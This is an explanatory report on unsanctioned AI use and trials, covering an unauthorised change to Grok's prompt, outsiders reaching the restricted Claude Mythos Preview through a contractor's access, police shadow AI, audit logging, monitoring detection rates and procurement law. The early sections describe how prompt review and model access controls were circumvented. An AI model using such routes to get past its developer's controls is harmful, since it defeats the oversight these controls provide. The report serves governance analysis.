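xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. Its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, put the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally reviewed changes to the prompt in the same way as changes to code, but it said that this process "was circumvented". It then reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

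xAI had given the same explanation for an earlier incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. If both explanations are true, xAI failed to close a known gap for about three months. They may also be incomplete. A company has an obvious interest in blaming an unnamed employee for an embarrassing political answer, and xAI published too little for outsiders to check. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

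Nobody has shown that the May change was a trial. The person responsible may have wanted to test a new instruction or to promote a political view. Either way, reviews that begin only when a company has a new model would miss such a change. Training a model takes months and involves many people, but one person can rewrite a prompt in minutes and change how the model answers everyone.

Users found the problem quickly because the answers were so strange. An instruction that made Grok's answers slightly more favourable to one politician would have been much harder to spot. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone can comment on changes. It also promised new checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. Publishing the prompts helps only if they are the ones Grok receives, and outsiders have to trust xAI that they are.

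### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to Jungco (2026) in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Members of a private online forum, whom Anthropic had never approved, gained access on launch day by using one member's position as a contractor and some informed guesswork.

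The group kept using Mythos for about two weeks. Fortune reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story later that month. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. This is consistent with curious people trying out a new model, but it is hard to verify without Anthropic's records.

Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's systems. The wording suggests that the company learned about the group from journalists, though companies also write this cautiously about things they already know. If journalists did alert it, Anthropic had missed two weeks of unauthorised use of a model open to only a short list of customers, even though the requests should have appeared in its usage logs.

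The Next Web reported in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* that Anthropic had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems. Misuse of the model was a greater concern, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos over what people might do with it, and someone could misuse it without damaging Anthropic's systems. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had cut off the group's access, exactly how the group got in, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

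The Next Web blames the decision to restrict access to the model through suppliers' systems instead of technical controls. Anthropic could vet companies such as Apple or Goldman Sachs, but it depended on each supplier to control who could log in. Police forces have the same difficulty when a supplier handles their data, but they can usually choose not to hire one, whereas AI companies depend on contractors for a lot of routine work.

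A minor case in September 2026 also involved contractors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) covered an investigation by the news site 404 Media into people hired to review AI output on OpenAI-related projects. Some lost their jobs or were removed from projects for using AI tools, which the projects explicitly banned. This was unapproved use but probably not a trial, since the workers seem to have wanted help with their tasks rather than to find out what the tools could do. The case suggests that people who work on AI break rules about it much as other employees do.

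### What the law requires before internal use

The closest equivalent to a detective opening a Clearview account would be a company's own staff quietly trying an unreleased model at work. None of the three cases involved this. OpenAI's pause of an internal model in 2026 did not either, because the company had approved the model's use and was monitoring it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most direct legal attempt to cover internal use of AI models. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or deciding to "use it extensively internally". The law defines a catastrophic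 risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

An engineer who tries a new model for an afternoon is probably not using it "extensively", but this is uncertain because Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 does not define the word. The experiment could still put the company in breach, because the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer fails to follow its own framework. If the framework requires approval for every internal use, an engineer who skips approval causes a violation. If it requires approval only for large-scale use, as OpenAI's does for some safeguards, there may be no violation. The law therefore gives companies a reason to leave small experiments out of their frameworks.

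SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, usually within 15 days. Unauthorised access counts only if it is to a model's weights and leads to death or injury. On the known facts, the use of Mythos would not qualify, because the group sent requests to a hosted model and no one is known to have been hurt. An unauthorised change to a prompt, like the one at xAI, would not qualify under that heading either.

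The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that a developer places on the market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. That exemption would usually cover a private experiment by staff, but not a test on the public like Microsoft's in India.

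The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Between full evaluations, they run lighter ones at trigger points they set themselves, which can include giving more people access to the model. The full safety report is due only when the model goes on the market. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, which might include a case like Mythos, depending on how serious a regulator judged it.

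A small staff experiment would therefore trigger few outside duties under either set of rules. Among the companies' own frameworks, the main exception is OpenAI's, which applies safeguards even during development to models rated "Critical". For less capable models, whether an experiment is unsanctioned depends mostly on internal access rules, which the companies rarely publish.

### How much the public record can show

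| Case | Control that failed | How it came to light | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | An employee told a director, and a former employee later went public | Well over a year |
| Grok, May 2025 | Review of prompt changes | Users saw strange answers | Hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Limits on who could log in | Journalists | About two weeks |

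All three cases involved people outside the company: search users in India, users of X, and members of an online forum. Any of these people could have noticed something or talked to a reporter. A trial that stayed within one research team would have no outside witnesses, so the public would be much less likely to hear about it. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how many trials have escaped review.

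Employees have also had reasons to keep quiet. Platformer reported in 2024 that agreements with OpenAI stopped the whistleblowers from saying more, although the company said it was removing some of the stricter terms. SB 53 now protects some staff who report dangers.

Reporters could test what police forces said about Clearview because a source leaked the company's search records. Nobody has published comparable records from an AI laboratory, so reporters cannot test the laboratories' statements in the same way.

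Hidden trials are not necessarily common at AI laboratories. Staff often have permission to use models that the public cannot, so they lack the main reason police officers and civil servants had for using outside tools. Many experiments with new models are also part of the job, and where a laboratory lets its researchers try whatever they have built, those trials don't need separate approval.

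## What can logs and monitoring detect, and what do they miss?

Nearly every trial of an online AI tool leaves a record somewhere, because the user's request has to reach someone else's computer. These records usually show that a person used a tool, less often what they typed, and almost never whether anyone had approved the use. An investigator has to combine them with other evidence, such as a list of approved tools or a conversation with the user.

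### Where a trial leaves traces

Suppose the New Zealand detective who was offered two months' free transcription uploads a few interviews without telling a supervisor. On a police computer, the upload probably passes through a web proxy, a server that connects staff to the internet. The proxy's log typically records the user or device, the time, the site's address and the amount of data sent. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so unless the force decrypts it at the proxy, the log contains neither the recording nor the transcript. A large upload is still a useful clue, because just reading a website doesn't send hundreds of megabytes to it.

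Monitoring also depends on a list of addresses known to belong to AI services, which goes out of date as new tools appear. When OVIC ordered Victoria's child protection department to block AI tools in 2024, it named 15 and required the department to scan regularly for new ones. The order left out AI features built into common search engines, which would have been hard to block without blocking the search engines too.

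Sign-in records can reveal the use of AI tools even when staff are at home. Many services let people log in with a work account, and the employer's identity system then records which service they joined, when, and what permissions they granted, such as access to a calendar or stored files. Permission records are the most direct way to find AI tools that staff have connected to other work systems, as many of BlackFog's survey respondents had. But sign-ups made with a private email address and a new password don't appear in these records.

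Management software on work computers lists the installed programs. It is most useful for finding models that run on the computer itself, as Whisper can, because these need no connection once downloaded. Such software can also identify devices on the network that the organisation doesn't own, according to TechRepublic's *UK's NCSC Publishes New Shadow IT Guidance*, though enrolling many kinds of device takes a lot of work. Network scanners look for unknown machines, such as a server on which a team has installed a model without telling anyone. Both tools may miss a chatbot used in a browser tab.

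Data-loss prevention software can check text for a card number, a classification label or a listed phrase before it leaves the computer. It is poor at detecting information that has no fixed pattern. As OVIC points out, a person may be identifiable even after their name is removed, so a paragraph about a family's circumstances can be personal information but contain nothing the software would recognise.

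Organisations can find AI subscriptions in expense claims and card statements, sometimes months after the purchase. These records contain nothing about free tools and little about tools that staff pay for themselves.

The company that runs the tool usually has the fullest record, which may include the account name, time, model version, prompt and answer. An employer with a business contract can often get some of this, but not for personal accounts. OVIC found that ChatGPT users could see their own history of prompts and replies but their employer could not, even if they had logged in on the employer's systems. An employee can show that history to an investigator, but can also delete it beforehand.

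Providers' records can also correct an employer's account, as Clearview's did for the RCMP. But the provider decides how long to keep them. OVIC warns that a provider may keep what staff enter indefinitely, which is bad for the people described in it, although it may help an investigator.

### Nearly 900 visitors in Victoria

After a child protection worker used ChatGPT in a court report, Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing searched its audit logs for July to December 2023. OVIC reported that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website in those six months.

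A visit is weak evidence of misuse, because it would look the same in the department's logs whether the employee typed nothing, asked for a recipe, or pasted in a child's case history. Many of the visits may also have broken no clear rule, since the department had no specific guidance on generative AI for most of that period.

The count also missed people, because it covered only ChatGPT on the department's own devices and left out phones, home computers and rival chatbots. So the number of staff who used a chatbot for work could have been higher or lower than 900.

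In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed everyone on the list, asking for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten people replied, with examples including translation, study, document writing and an Outlook macro. Anyone who had entered client records had little reason to answer, and many others probably ignored the email as they ignore most surveys. OVIC concluded that the department did not know the nature, extent or appropriateness of its staff's use.

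The department has since begun to monitor its logs continuously and to send automatic reminders of its guidelines to staff who use particular AI tools. Disciplinary action would require much stronger evidence than these logs provide, but they are a sensible basis for reminders, which can be sent without knowing what an employee typed and do little harm if they reach the wrong person.

### What a useful audit log contains

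To reconstruct a trial, an investigator needs to know the user, the time, the tool and its version, the input, the output, and the purpose. Suppose an AI tool omits the word "not" when transcribing a suspect's answer, and someone notices a year later. The user and time identify the session. The input and output let the investigator compare the recording with the transcript. The version matters because the supplier may have replaced the model since, so uploading the recording again could produce a different transcript.

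The purpose field shows whether a user was running a test on an old recording or working on a live case. It is the hardest field to fill because software can record the other five automatically, but the user has to supply the purpose. A short text box for a case number or the word "test" would be enough, although people in a hurry may not fill it in accurately.

The Australian Federal Police's Clearview trial lacked most of these records, and New Zealand Police began using Whisper without detailed audit controls. Both gaps made it harder to check what officers had done.

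A complete log creates a risk because it is a second copy of everything sensitive that staff enter. For large or sensitive files, the log can hold a reference to the original and a hash, a short code computed from the file that would differ if anyone altered the file. If a detective gives an AI tool an interview recording, for example, an investigator can later confirm which recording the detective used without the log containing the interview.

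No single office can review such a log properly. Security analysts can tell who connected to what, but they mostly look for intruders, and a detective visiting a transcription website doesn't look like an intruder. A privacy officer can judge whether the data should have left the organisation. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether the purpose was legitimate, and that person should come from outside the team that ran the trial. Surveys suggest that senior staff use unapproved tools more than others do, so the reviewer also needs a way to report concerns without going through the user's manager.

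### An invented example: how much use is visible

In an invented example, staff at a ministry use unapproved AI tools 1,000 times in a month. Half of those uses are on devices the ministry manages, so 500 can reach its logs. The monitoring software's watch list covers the tools involved in 70% of those, so it recognises 350. The ministry has kept the logs for 90% of the recognised uses, so an investigator can find 315 of the 1,000 uses.

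0.50 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.315, or 31.5%

More than two-thirds of the use is invisible, even though none of the three percentages looks terrible. Perfect record-keeping would raise the visible share only to 35%, and a perfect watch list would raise it to 45%. Moving all use onto managed devices would raise it to 63%, but that is also the hardest change to make.

The calculation assumes that the three layers are independent and that staff use each tool about equally often. Neither is likely. The watch list probably includes the most popular tools, which would raise the visible share of use. But staff who know which tools are listed may open them on their phones, which would lower it. If the layers are not independent, the same three percentages are compatible with a visible share anywhere between 10% and 50%.

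The visible third may also be unrepresentative. If employees keep their more questionable experiments off work computers, the logs will make the ministry's staff look more careful than they are.

### An invented example: how many flags are right

Monitoring software also flags people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program monitors 10,000 employees. It flags 90% of those running an unsanctioned trial (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of everybody else (its false-positive rate).

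| | 5% of staff involved | 0.1% of staff involved |
|---|---|---|
| Employees running a trial | 500 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 9 |
| Wrong flags | 190 | About 200 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 70% | About 4% |

The program is equally accurate in both columns. The results differ because almost everyone in the second column is innocent, so the roughly 200 people it wrongly flags (2% of nearly 10,000) far outnumber the nine it correctly flags. A manager who hears that the program is "90% accurate" could easily assume that a flagged employee is probably guilty, when the chance is about one in 23.

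The first column is closer to everyday chatbot use, since even the lowest survey estimates put that at more than 5% of staff. The second is closer to a rarer and more serious event, such as an officer testing a banned face search engine. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09% for half of the flags in the second column to be correct.

Another remedy is to check each flagged person by a second method, such as comparing the web log with sign-in records. If the second check were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the two checks often make the same mistakes. For example, both may flag a privacy officer whose approved research involves visiting AI websites.

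The 90% sensitivity also applies only to the use that the program monitors. If it monitors 31.5% of unapproved use, as at the invented ministry, it detects about 28% of all unapproved use.

### What the law requires organisations to record

The European Union's AI Act has detailed logging rules for high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in policing and employment, but these rules do not apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that built the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article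 26*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

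American federal agencies have a newer and broader logging duty. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, replaced the 2021 logging rules on 22 May. It requires each agency to keep its logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and to make them readily available to its top-level security centre.

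Neither set of rules requires everything an investigator would want. The European column in this table gives the minimum requirements for remote biometric identification, which includes face-matching tools, as listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

| Field | EU minimum for biometric identification | US federal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| User | People who verified the results | Identity used for each operation |
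| Time | Start and end of each use | Accurate timestamp |
| Tool and version | Database searched | Network address of the destination |
| Input | Only if the search led to a match | Items accessed, modified or destroyed |
| Output | Not listed | Not listed |
| Purpose | Not listed | Not listed |

The European minimum would leave a gap in a case like the Clearview trials, where most searches in some forces found nobody. The log could omit the photographs from unsuccessful searches, even though officers had sent them to an outside company. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring police to document each use of such a system in the case file when they search recorded material. An officer who kept the report vague, as one in Florida suggested doing, would then be breaking the law.

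In the United States, 20 of 23 agencies missed a deadline under the earlier federal logging rules, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). OMB says some of those rules were neither workable nor affordable for most agencies. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that the new timetable started on 20 August, when the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, published its technical guide. Agencies therefore have until 18 December 2026 to reach the first maturity level and until early July 2027 to reach the third, called "Advanced".

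At the first level, an agency must list at least 70% of a system's equipment and software and collect the required logs from at least half of those, so the logs may cover as little as 35% of the system. At the Advanced level, they cover at least 81%. That level also requires only three months of searchable logs, half the period in the memo's baseline.

### Do these duties reach a tool nobody registered?

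Article 26 of the EU AI Act bars public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, but the ban doesn't help a police force find out that a detective has opened a free account. The duty to keep logs doesn't help either, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the logs of a personal account are on the provider's computers.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether an employer is a deployer in such cases. The Act's definition covers an organisation that uses a system "under its authority". The law firm Freshfields considers it unclear whether this includes employers who merely allow or tolerate free tools in a browser, but thinks it more likely if the tools are integral to the work. TechRadar's *Shadow AI is a security problem* takes the stricter view that employers have a deployer's duties whether or not they sanctioned the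 tool. That seems overstated, particularly where an employer has banned the tool and tried to block it. It is more persuasive where managers do nothing despite knowing that staff screen job applicants with a chatbot.

The American memo covers systems that an agency owns or operates, or that others run on its behalf. An employee's free chatbot account is not one of these, but the agency's network is, so a visit to the chatbot from a work laptop should appear in the logs and stay there for a year. Someone still has to search for that visit, and the memo directs agencies to look mainly for attackers.

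The memo doesn't cover most American police officers because they work for cities, counties or states. CISA encourages other government organisations to use its guide as a benchmark (Help Net Security, *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*), but they don't have to.

Federal AI use inventories can also miss unsanctioned trials. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires most agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year, and requires an agency's chief AI officer to certify any pilot that skips the usual safeguards for high-impact AI. Both requirements work only if an official knows about the tool. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB also accepts that agencies cannot individually report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. For some kinds, they need only certify that such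 uses exist, unless the use is high-impact.

In its current guidance, Victoria's regulator expects public bodies that use public AI tools to have a formal process for monitoring risks and controls. They are also expected to notify the regulator if staff or contractors enter personal information, or other material not cleared for release, into such a tool. But a department that can see only website visits, as Victoria's child protection department could, will rarely know that this has happened.

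### Customer checks and usage logs for restricted models

The developer of a restricted model is better placed than the employer to notice unauthorised use, because it receives every request to the model. Proposals for overseeing such access borrow from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to identify their clients. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. That proposal concerned rented computing power, but a developer could apply the same idea to access to a finished model.

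In the Mythos case, a contractor's position helped outsiders get in, which suggests that checking companies is not enough. The developer would need to know each individual user, including those at suppliers, and give each a separate login tied to a physical key or a particular device. It could then compare its usage log with the list of approved people every day. It would also quickly notice an account that suddenly sent requests from several cities.

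False alarms are less of a problem for a developer monitoring a restricted model than for a large ministry. If the model has 200 approved users and the software wrongly flags 2% of them, the developer has to investigate about four false alarms, which is manageable even if real intrusions are extremely rare.

The checks would still miss an approved user who runs requests for a friend, unless the requests looked odd. To spot odd requests, the developer has to keep and examine prompts, and its customers may object. For example, a bank that tests its own defences with a cyber model will type in details of its weaknesses, which it won't want stored elsewhere. The developer could keep the time, user and volume of all requests, but store the text only briefly and encrypt it. Storing the text briefly would leave less time to investigate suspected misuse.

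Laboratories need similar logs for their own staff. At first, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all use of Astra with tools, and a log that starts late cannot show who tried the model earlier.

### The privacy objection

Prompts can reveal much more about employees than a list of the websites they visit. People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts and difficult managers, sometimes on a work computer during a lunch break. An employer that reads every prompt to find a few unsanctioned trials will also see a great deal of private information it has no need to know, and might come across a complaint that an employee is drafting about it.

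In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employee who was dismissed after the company read their private messages on an account set up for work. The court ruled that the Romanian courts had violated the employee's right to private life by failing to protect it properly. Among other things, they had not established whether the employee was warned of the monitoring in advance, or whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. Employers can still monitor staff under the ruling, but it makes secret and unlimited monitoring hard to defend.

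A second objection is that monitoring drives AI use onto personal phones, where the employer can't see it. The International Bar Association's *Mitigating the risks of ‘shadow AI’* reports that employees already tend to use unapproved tools on their own devices. Some decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey avoided approved tools partly because they did not want to be monitored. The NCSC says that punishing people for shadow IT makes their colleagues reluctant to talk about their own.

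The size of this effect is uncertain. Staff in New Zealand took police evidence home, but mainly because they lacked a fast approved tool. The warnings about shadow IT being pushed into secrecy concern bans, which are a much stronger measure than logging. Even a modest shift would matter, though. If monitoring cut the share of use on managed devices from 50% to 30% at the invented ministry, the visible share would drop from 31.5% to about 19%. Managers would see fewer visits in the logs and might wrongly conclude that the policy was working.

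The strongest reply to the privacy objection is that staff are not the only people whose privacy is at stake. In the Victorian case, the mother, the father and a carer said they felt anxious or overwhelmed when they learned that their information had gone to OpenAI. They had no choice about appearing in the file, whereas the worker could have chosen not to use the chatbot.

Logs can also protect employees. If the Victorian worker entered no personal information, as they claimed, a record of the prompts would have proved it.

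These replies justify limited monitoring more than reading everything. An employer can log visits to AI tools on all work devices, tell staff it does so, and send automatic reminders. It can read prompts only in approved tools that handle sensitive records, or when it has a specific reason for suspicion. It should also keep the logs out of performance reviews, so that staff have less reason to avoid the approved tools.

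Digital Watch's *Shadow AI becomes a new governance challenge for European organisations* reports that guidance from EU cybersecurity bodies increasingly favours providing approved alternatives, with logging among the key controls. Unlike surveillance alone, this combination gives people a reason to use tools that are logged. It does little about someone who tries a new tool on a personal phone out of curiosity.

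## Can purchasing and approval rules stop a trial that costs nothing?

Purchasing rules rarely stop a free trial, because they take effect only when someone asks to spend money. Approval rules can cover free tools as well, but they depend on staff asking before they start. New Zealand Police adopted a strict approval rule after the Clearview trial. The rule settled who could approve a trial, but staff have since used other AI tools without approval.

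### Four ways past the finance office

In an ordinary software purchase, a manager requests the money and the finance office holds it back until other people have agreed. A lawyer reads the contract, a security specialist asks where the data will go, and a privacy officer checks whose data it is. The finance staff can enforce these checks without understanding AI.

An employee can avoid all of this by using a tool that costs nothing, or so little that nobody asks about it.

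| Route | What reaches the finance office | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial | Nothing | Clearview AI's 30-day accounts |
| Small card purchase | A line on a card statement, after the purchase | A video service used by an office of the US Commerce Department |
| Personal subscription | Nothing, unless the employee claims the money back | The 17% of employees in IDC's survey who pay for their own AI tools |
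| New feature in existing software | Often nothing, or a routine renewal | Face recognition inside Cellebrite, the phone-search software New Zealand Police use |

An organisation can catch some free trials by reviewing software separately from paying for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, does this in one of its technology units. The unit's handbook directs staff to a technical review for any software GSA has not yet approved, and requires a purchase request only if the software costs money. Free software therefore gets the same technical review as paid software, if someone submits it.

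### American limits on free services

US federal agencies face two further limits on free tools under the Antideficiency Act, which stops officials from committing money that Congress has not provided.

One limit comes from the indemnity often included in the terms people accept when they open an online account. An indemnity is a promise to cover the company's losses if the customer's use of the product leads to a claim. Nobody can know the size of such a claim in advance, so an official who accepts an unlimited indemnity could commit the government to pay more than it has.

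In 2012 Justice Department lawyers considered two examples from the Commerce Department. An employee with no authority to sign contracts had opened free accounts on three image websites. Another office in the department had subscribed to a video service for two years, paying quarterly with a government purchase card. Werfel (2013) sent the lawyers' opinion to all federal agencies in *Antideficiency Act Implications of Certain Online Terms of Service Agreements*.

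The lawyers did not rule on the two examples, but they concluded that an employee who accepts an unlimited indemnity breaks the Act if they have authority to make contracts, but not otherwise, because without that authority they cannot bind the government. The Act therefore restrains officials with purchase cards more than ordinary employees with free accounts, who are probably more likely to start an unsanctioned trial.

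A clause in federal purchasing rules now makes these indemnities unenforceable, and it applies automatically to every small card purchase, according to FindLaw's *Unenforceability of unauthorized obligations in micro-purchases*. The clause protects the budget but also removes one reason for a lawyer to read the terms beforehand.

The Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies or where another law allows it. The ban is meant to stop suppliers from working unasked and demanding payment later. Agencies may still sign a formal contract under which the supplier charges the government nothing, as the Government Accountability Office's *No-Cost Contracts Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) explains. The government's main purchasing regulation does not apply to such contracts because they spend no public money, but civilian agencies must still follow the law on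 competition between suppliers.

An agency could lawfully run a free AI trial under a no-cost contract signed by an authorised official. It is less clear how the ban applies when an employee just clicks "accept". The no-cost contracts the auditors had examined by 2008 covered services such as estate agency, conference planning and haircuts for military recruits, but not software.

Both limits protect public money rather than the people whose photographs or case files an employee uploads. Neither binds state, county or city police.

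OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers how federal agencies buy AI. It bars suppliers from training their models on non-public government data without consent, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency can write that condition into a contract, but an employee who opens a free account gets the supplier's standard terms.

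AI features in ordinary software may also fall outside these rules. The law firm Covington reads OMB's two 2025 AI memos as aimed at software that people use mainly for its AI, rather than software that merely includes some (*OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements*, 2025). A chatbot button added to a word processor by an update might not be covered.

### New Zealand's stocktake

In May 2020, after concerns about the Clearview trial, New Zealand's police commissioner asked for a review of what other new technology the force was using. New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020) found close to 20 tools that staff had tested, trialled or adopted.

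Some tools reached the force by routes a purchasing office could easily miss. A police technical investigator wrote a program to copy material from darknet sites, and nobody sought formal approval before its first use. Officers first trained in 2011 on a program for finding people who share child abuse material, and reviewers could not tell whether anyone had approved it. A supplier offered a system for storing witnesses' photographs at no extra cost. Cellebrite came with a face recognition function, which police had not used but an officer could have started using without buying anything.

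The review also found that the Clearview test went ahead without a privacy impact assessment because the force's legal and privacy staff treated it as a step that came before such checks. They knew about the test and advised that an assessment and a legal review would be necessary if police wanted to keep using the software afterwards. But a test sends a suspect's photograph to the same company as an investigation would, and in this one three users ran 49 searches with real case data, more than the 30 or so that the force had described earlier.

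The review concluded that the force's use of new technology had been "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through". One reason for caution is that the reviewer was a privacy adviser in the same group as the privacy staff who had given the Clearview advice. The review also left out covert surveillance and, to finish quickly, covered only selected parts of the force, so the true number of tools was probably higher.

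### The rule that followed

The force released its new policy in September 2020. It covered contractors as well as staff, and included guidance for people approached by a company offering a trial, according to 1News' *Police commit to new rules after unauthorised trial of facial recognition technology*.

The current New Zealand Police procedure, with its two senior bodies, would have caught both mistakes in the Clearview case. A lower-level governance group can no longer approve a trial on its own, and trials need the same approval as permanent use. The procedure also covers extra functions in software the force already has. In an emergency, staff can take a request straight to the executive who normally makes the final decision. The policy sets no penalty of its own for an unauthorised trial.

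New Zealand Police's *Next steps in Police’s commitment to the safe and responsible use* (2021) announced an independent panel of six experts, one of two outside checks the force added that year. The panel gives ethical and policy advice, but the force decides which proposals to send it and cannot always publish the advice.

The Expert Panel on Emergent Technologies questioned why a draft of the policy exempted tools that the public never deals with directly. That exemption might have covered the darknet program, which gathers information about some ordinary people although they would never encounter it. The July 2024 version of the policy does not exempt tools that gather new data about the public.

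The other check was a public list of the technology used by New Zealand Police, first published in July 2021. The force says the list covers significant public-facing tools and some others. Journalists and lawyers can compare it with what they learn from court cases or released documents. But the list can include only tools the force knows about, and the force chooses which of those to publish.

### How well the policy worked

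Before he joined the force, Andrew Chen told 1News in 2020 that the real test would be whether the policy affected operational work. The evidence since then is mixed.

Investigators went beyond the limits on Whisper and put evidence into Google Translate, which nobody had approved for that use. They were short of time, but the policy already had an emergency route. Either they did not know about it, or they thought even an urgent request would take too long when they could use a free translation website immediately.

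The policy worked better when staff used it. When the force planned to reintroduce Whisper within Cellebrite, the proposal went to the Security and Privacy Reference Group, which noticed the missing controls. A purchasing office might never have looked at the proposal, because it was for a new function in an existing tool. The public list was less useful because it did not mention translation. Pennington reported that in October 2026 Detective Inspector Stuart Mills told RNZ that police had "developed approved solutions" but did not name any.

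A much smaller case in September 2026 shows how easily staff can overlook the rules. An Auckland police employee thought a photograph of a recovered bass guitar was too blurry for Facebook and used AI to improve it. The software put the logo of Squier, a budget brand, on a Fender worth $4,299. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026) reported that the edit broke the force's AI policy. Commenters mocked the valuation, and police deleted the post after RNZ asked about it.

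The employee probably saw the edit as tidying up a picture, not trialling a new policing technology. A rule that depends on people recognising a trial will miss such cases, even though the same edit to a blurred number plate could send detectives after the wrong car.

These breaches do not show that the policy failed overall, because the trials it prevented leave few public traces. For example, an officer who mentioned a free offer to a supervisor and then dropped the idea would not appear in any news report.

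### Australia's smaller fix

The Australian Federal Police made a narrower change after their own Clearview trial. They tightened control over free online trials and appointed one person in the child exploitation centre to evaluate similar software, iTnews reported.

A local evaluator has an advantage over New Zealand's committees because staff know whom to ask and can get a first answer in an afternoon. But the evaluator belongs to the unit that wants the tool, and in Clearview's case, members of that unit had already judged the risks to be manageable.

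Falk, the privacy commissioner, had good reason to doubt that these changes would prevent a repeat, because evaluators can't assess a tool if nobody tells them about it.

An organisation could combine the two approaches. The local evaluator could take requests and allow quick tests on invented data, while a body outside the unit decides whether anyone may upload information about real people.

### What an AI inventory can contain

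US federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, along with any waivers of the safeguards for high-impact AI and the reasons for those waivers, according to National Law Review. Covington describes high-impact uses as those where the AI's output is a principal basis for certain decisions or actions. Agencies must stop or pause any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum safeguards.

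Agencies can report some common uses collectively. OMB's examples include scheduling meetings and recording how long tasks take. This saves a lot of paperwork, but one entry can cover many offices, so a reader may not learn which of them use the tool.

An inventory lists what staff declare, so it can miss tools they don't. In New Zealand's stocktake, reviewers who went looking found tools with no clear record of approval. The five federal agencies that told congressional auditors they had not used Clearview may also have missed some use, because an agency can't list use it doesn't know about.

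An organisation can estimate how complete its inventory is by comparing it with a second source. Suppose an agency's inventory lists 40 AI tools, while its network logs show 30, and 12 tools appear in both. The inventory therefore contains 12 of the 30 logged tools, or 40%. If it is equally good at including tools that the logs miss, the 40 listed tools are about 40% of the total:

40 ÷ (12 ÷ 30) = 100

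The agency has seen 58 different tools in all, so about 42 appear in neither source. This estimate is more informative than even a fully completed inventory, but it is probably too low. It assumes that the inventory and the logs are independent, and a chatbot on a personal phone is likely to be missing from both.

### Bans

New Zealand Police banned generative AI on their devices in 2023. A year later the force had no plans to change the ban, and a spokesperson said any change would first need "rigorous assurances" about a product's effectiveness, security, fairness and accountability, according to RNZ's *Police not looking to alter their ban on use of generative AI* (2024). Investigators began using Whisper that same year. RNZ's later reporting treats Whisper as generative AI, though some people might not, since it converts speech into text instead of composing something new. If Whisper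 counts as generative AI, the ban did not stop staff from using AI when they had a pressing need.

San Diego's police department banned officers from using public AI tools such as ChatGPT in late 2025. By October 2026 it was looking for a product to help write police reports, which officials hoped would reduce paperwork and return officers to patrol. KOGO's *SDPD To Use A.I.?* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reverse the ban, but the department could buy an approved report-writing tool and still forbid ChatGPT. The change doesn't show whether officers had obeyed the ban.

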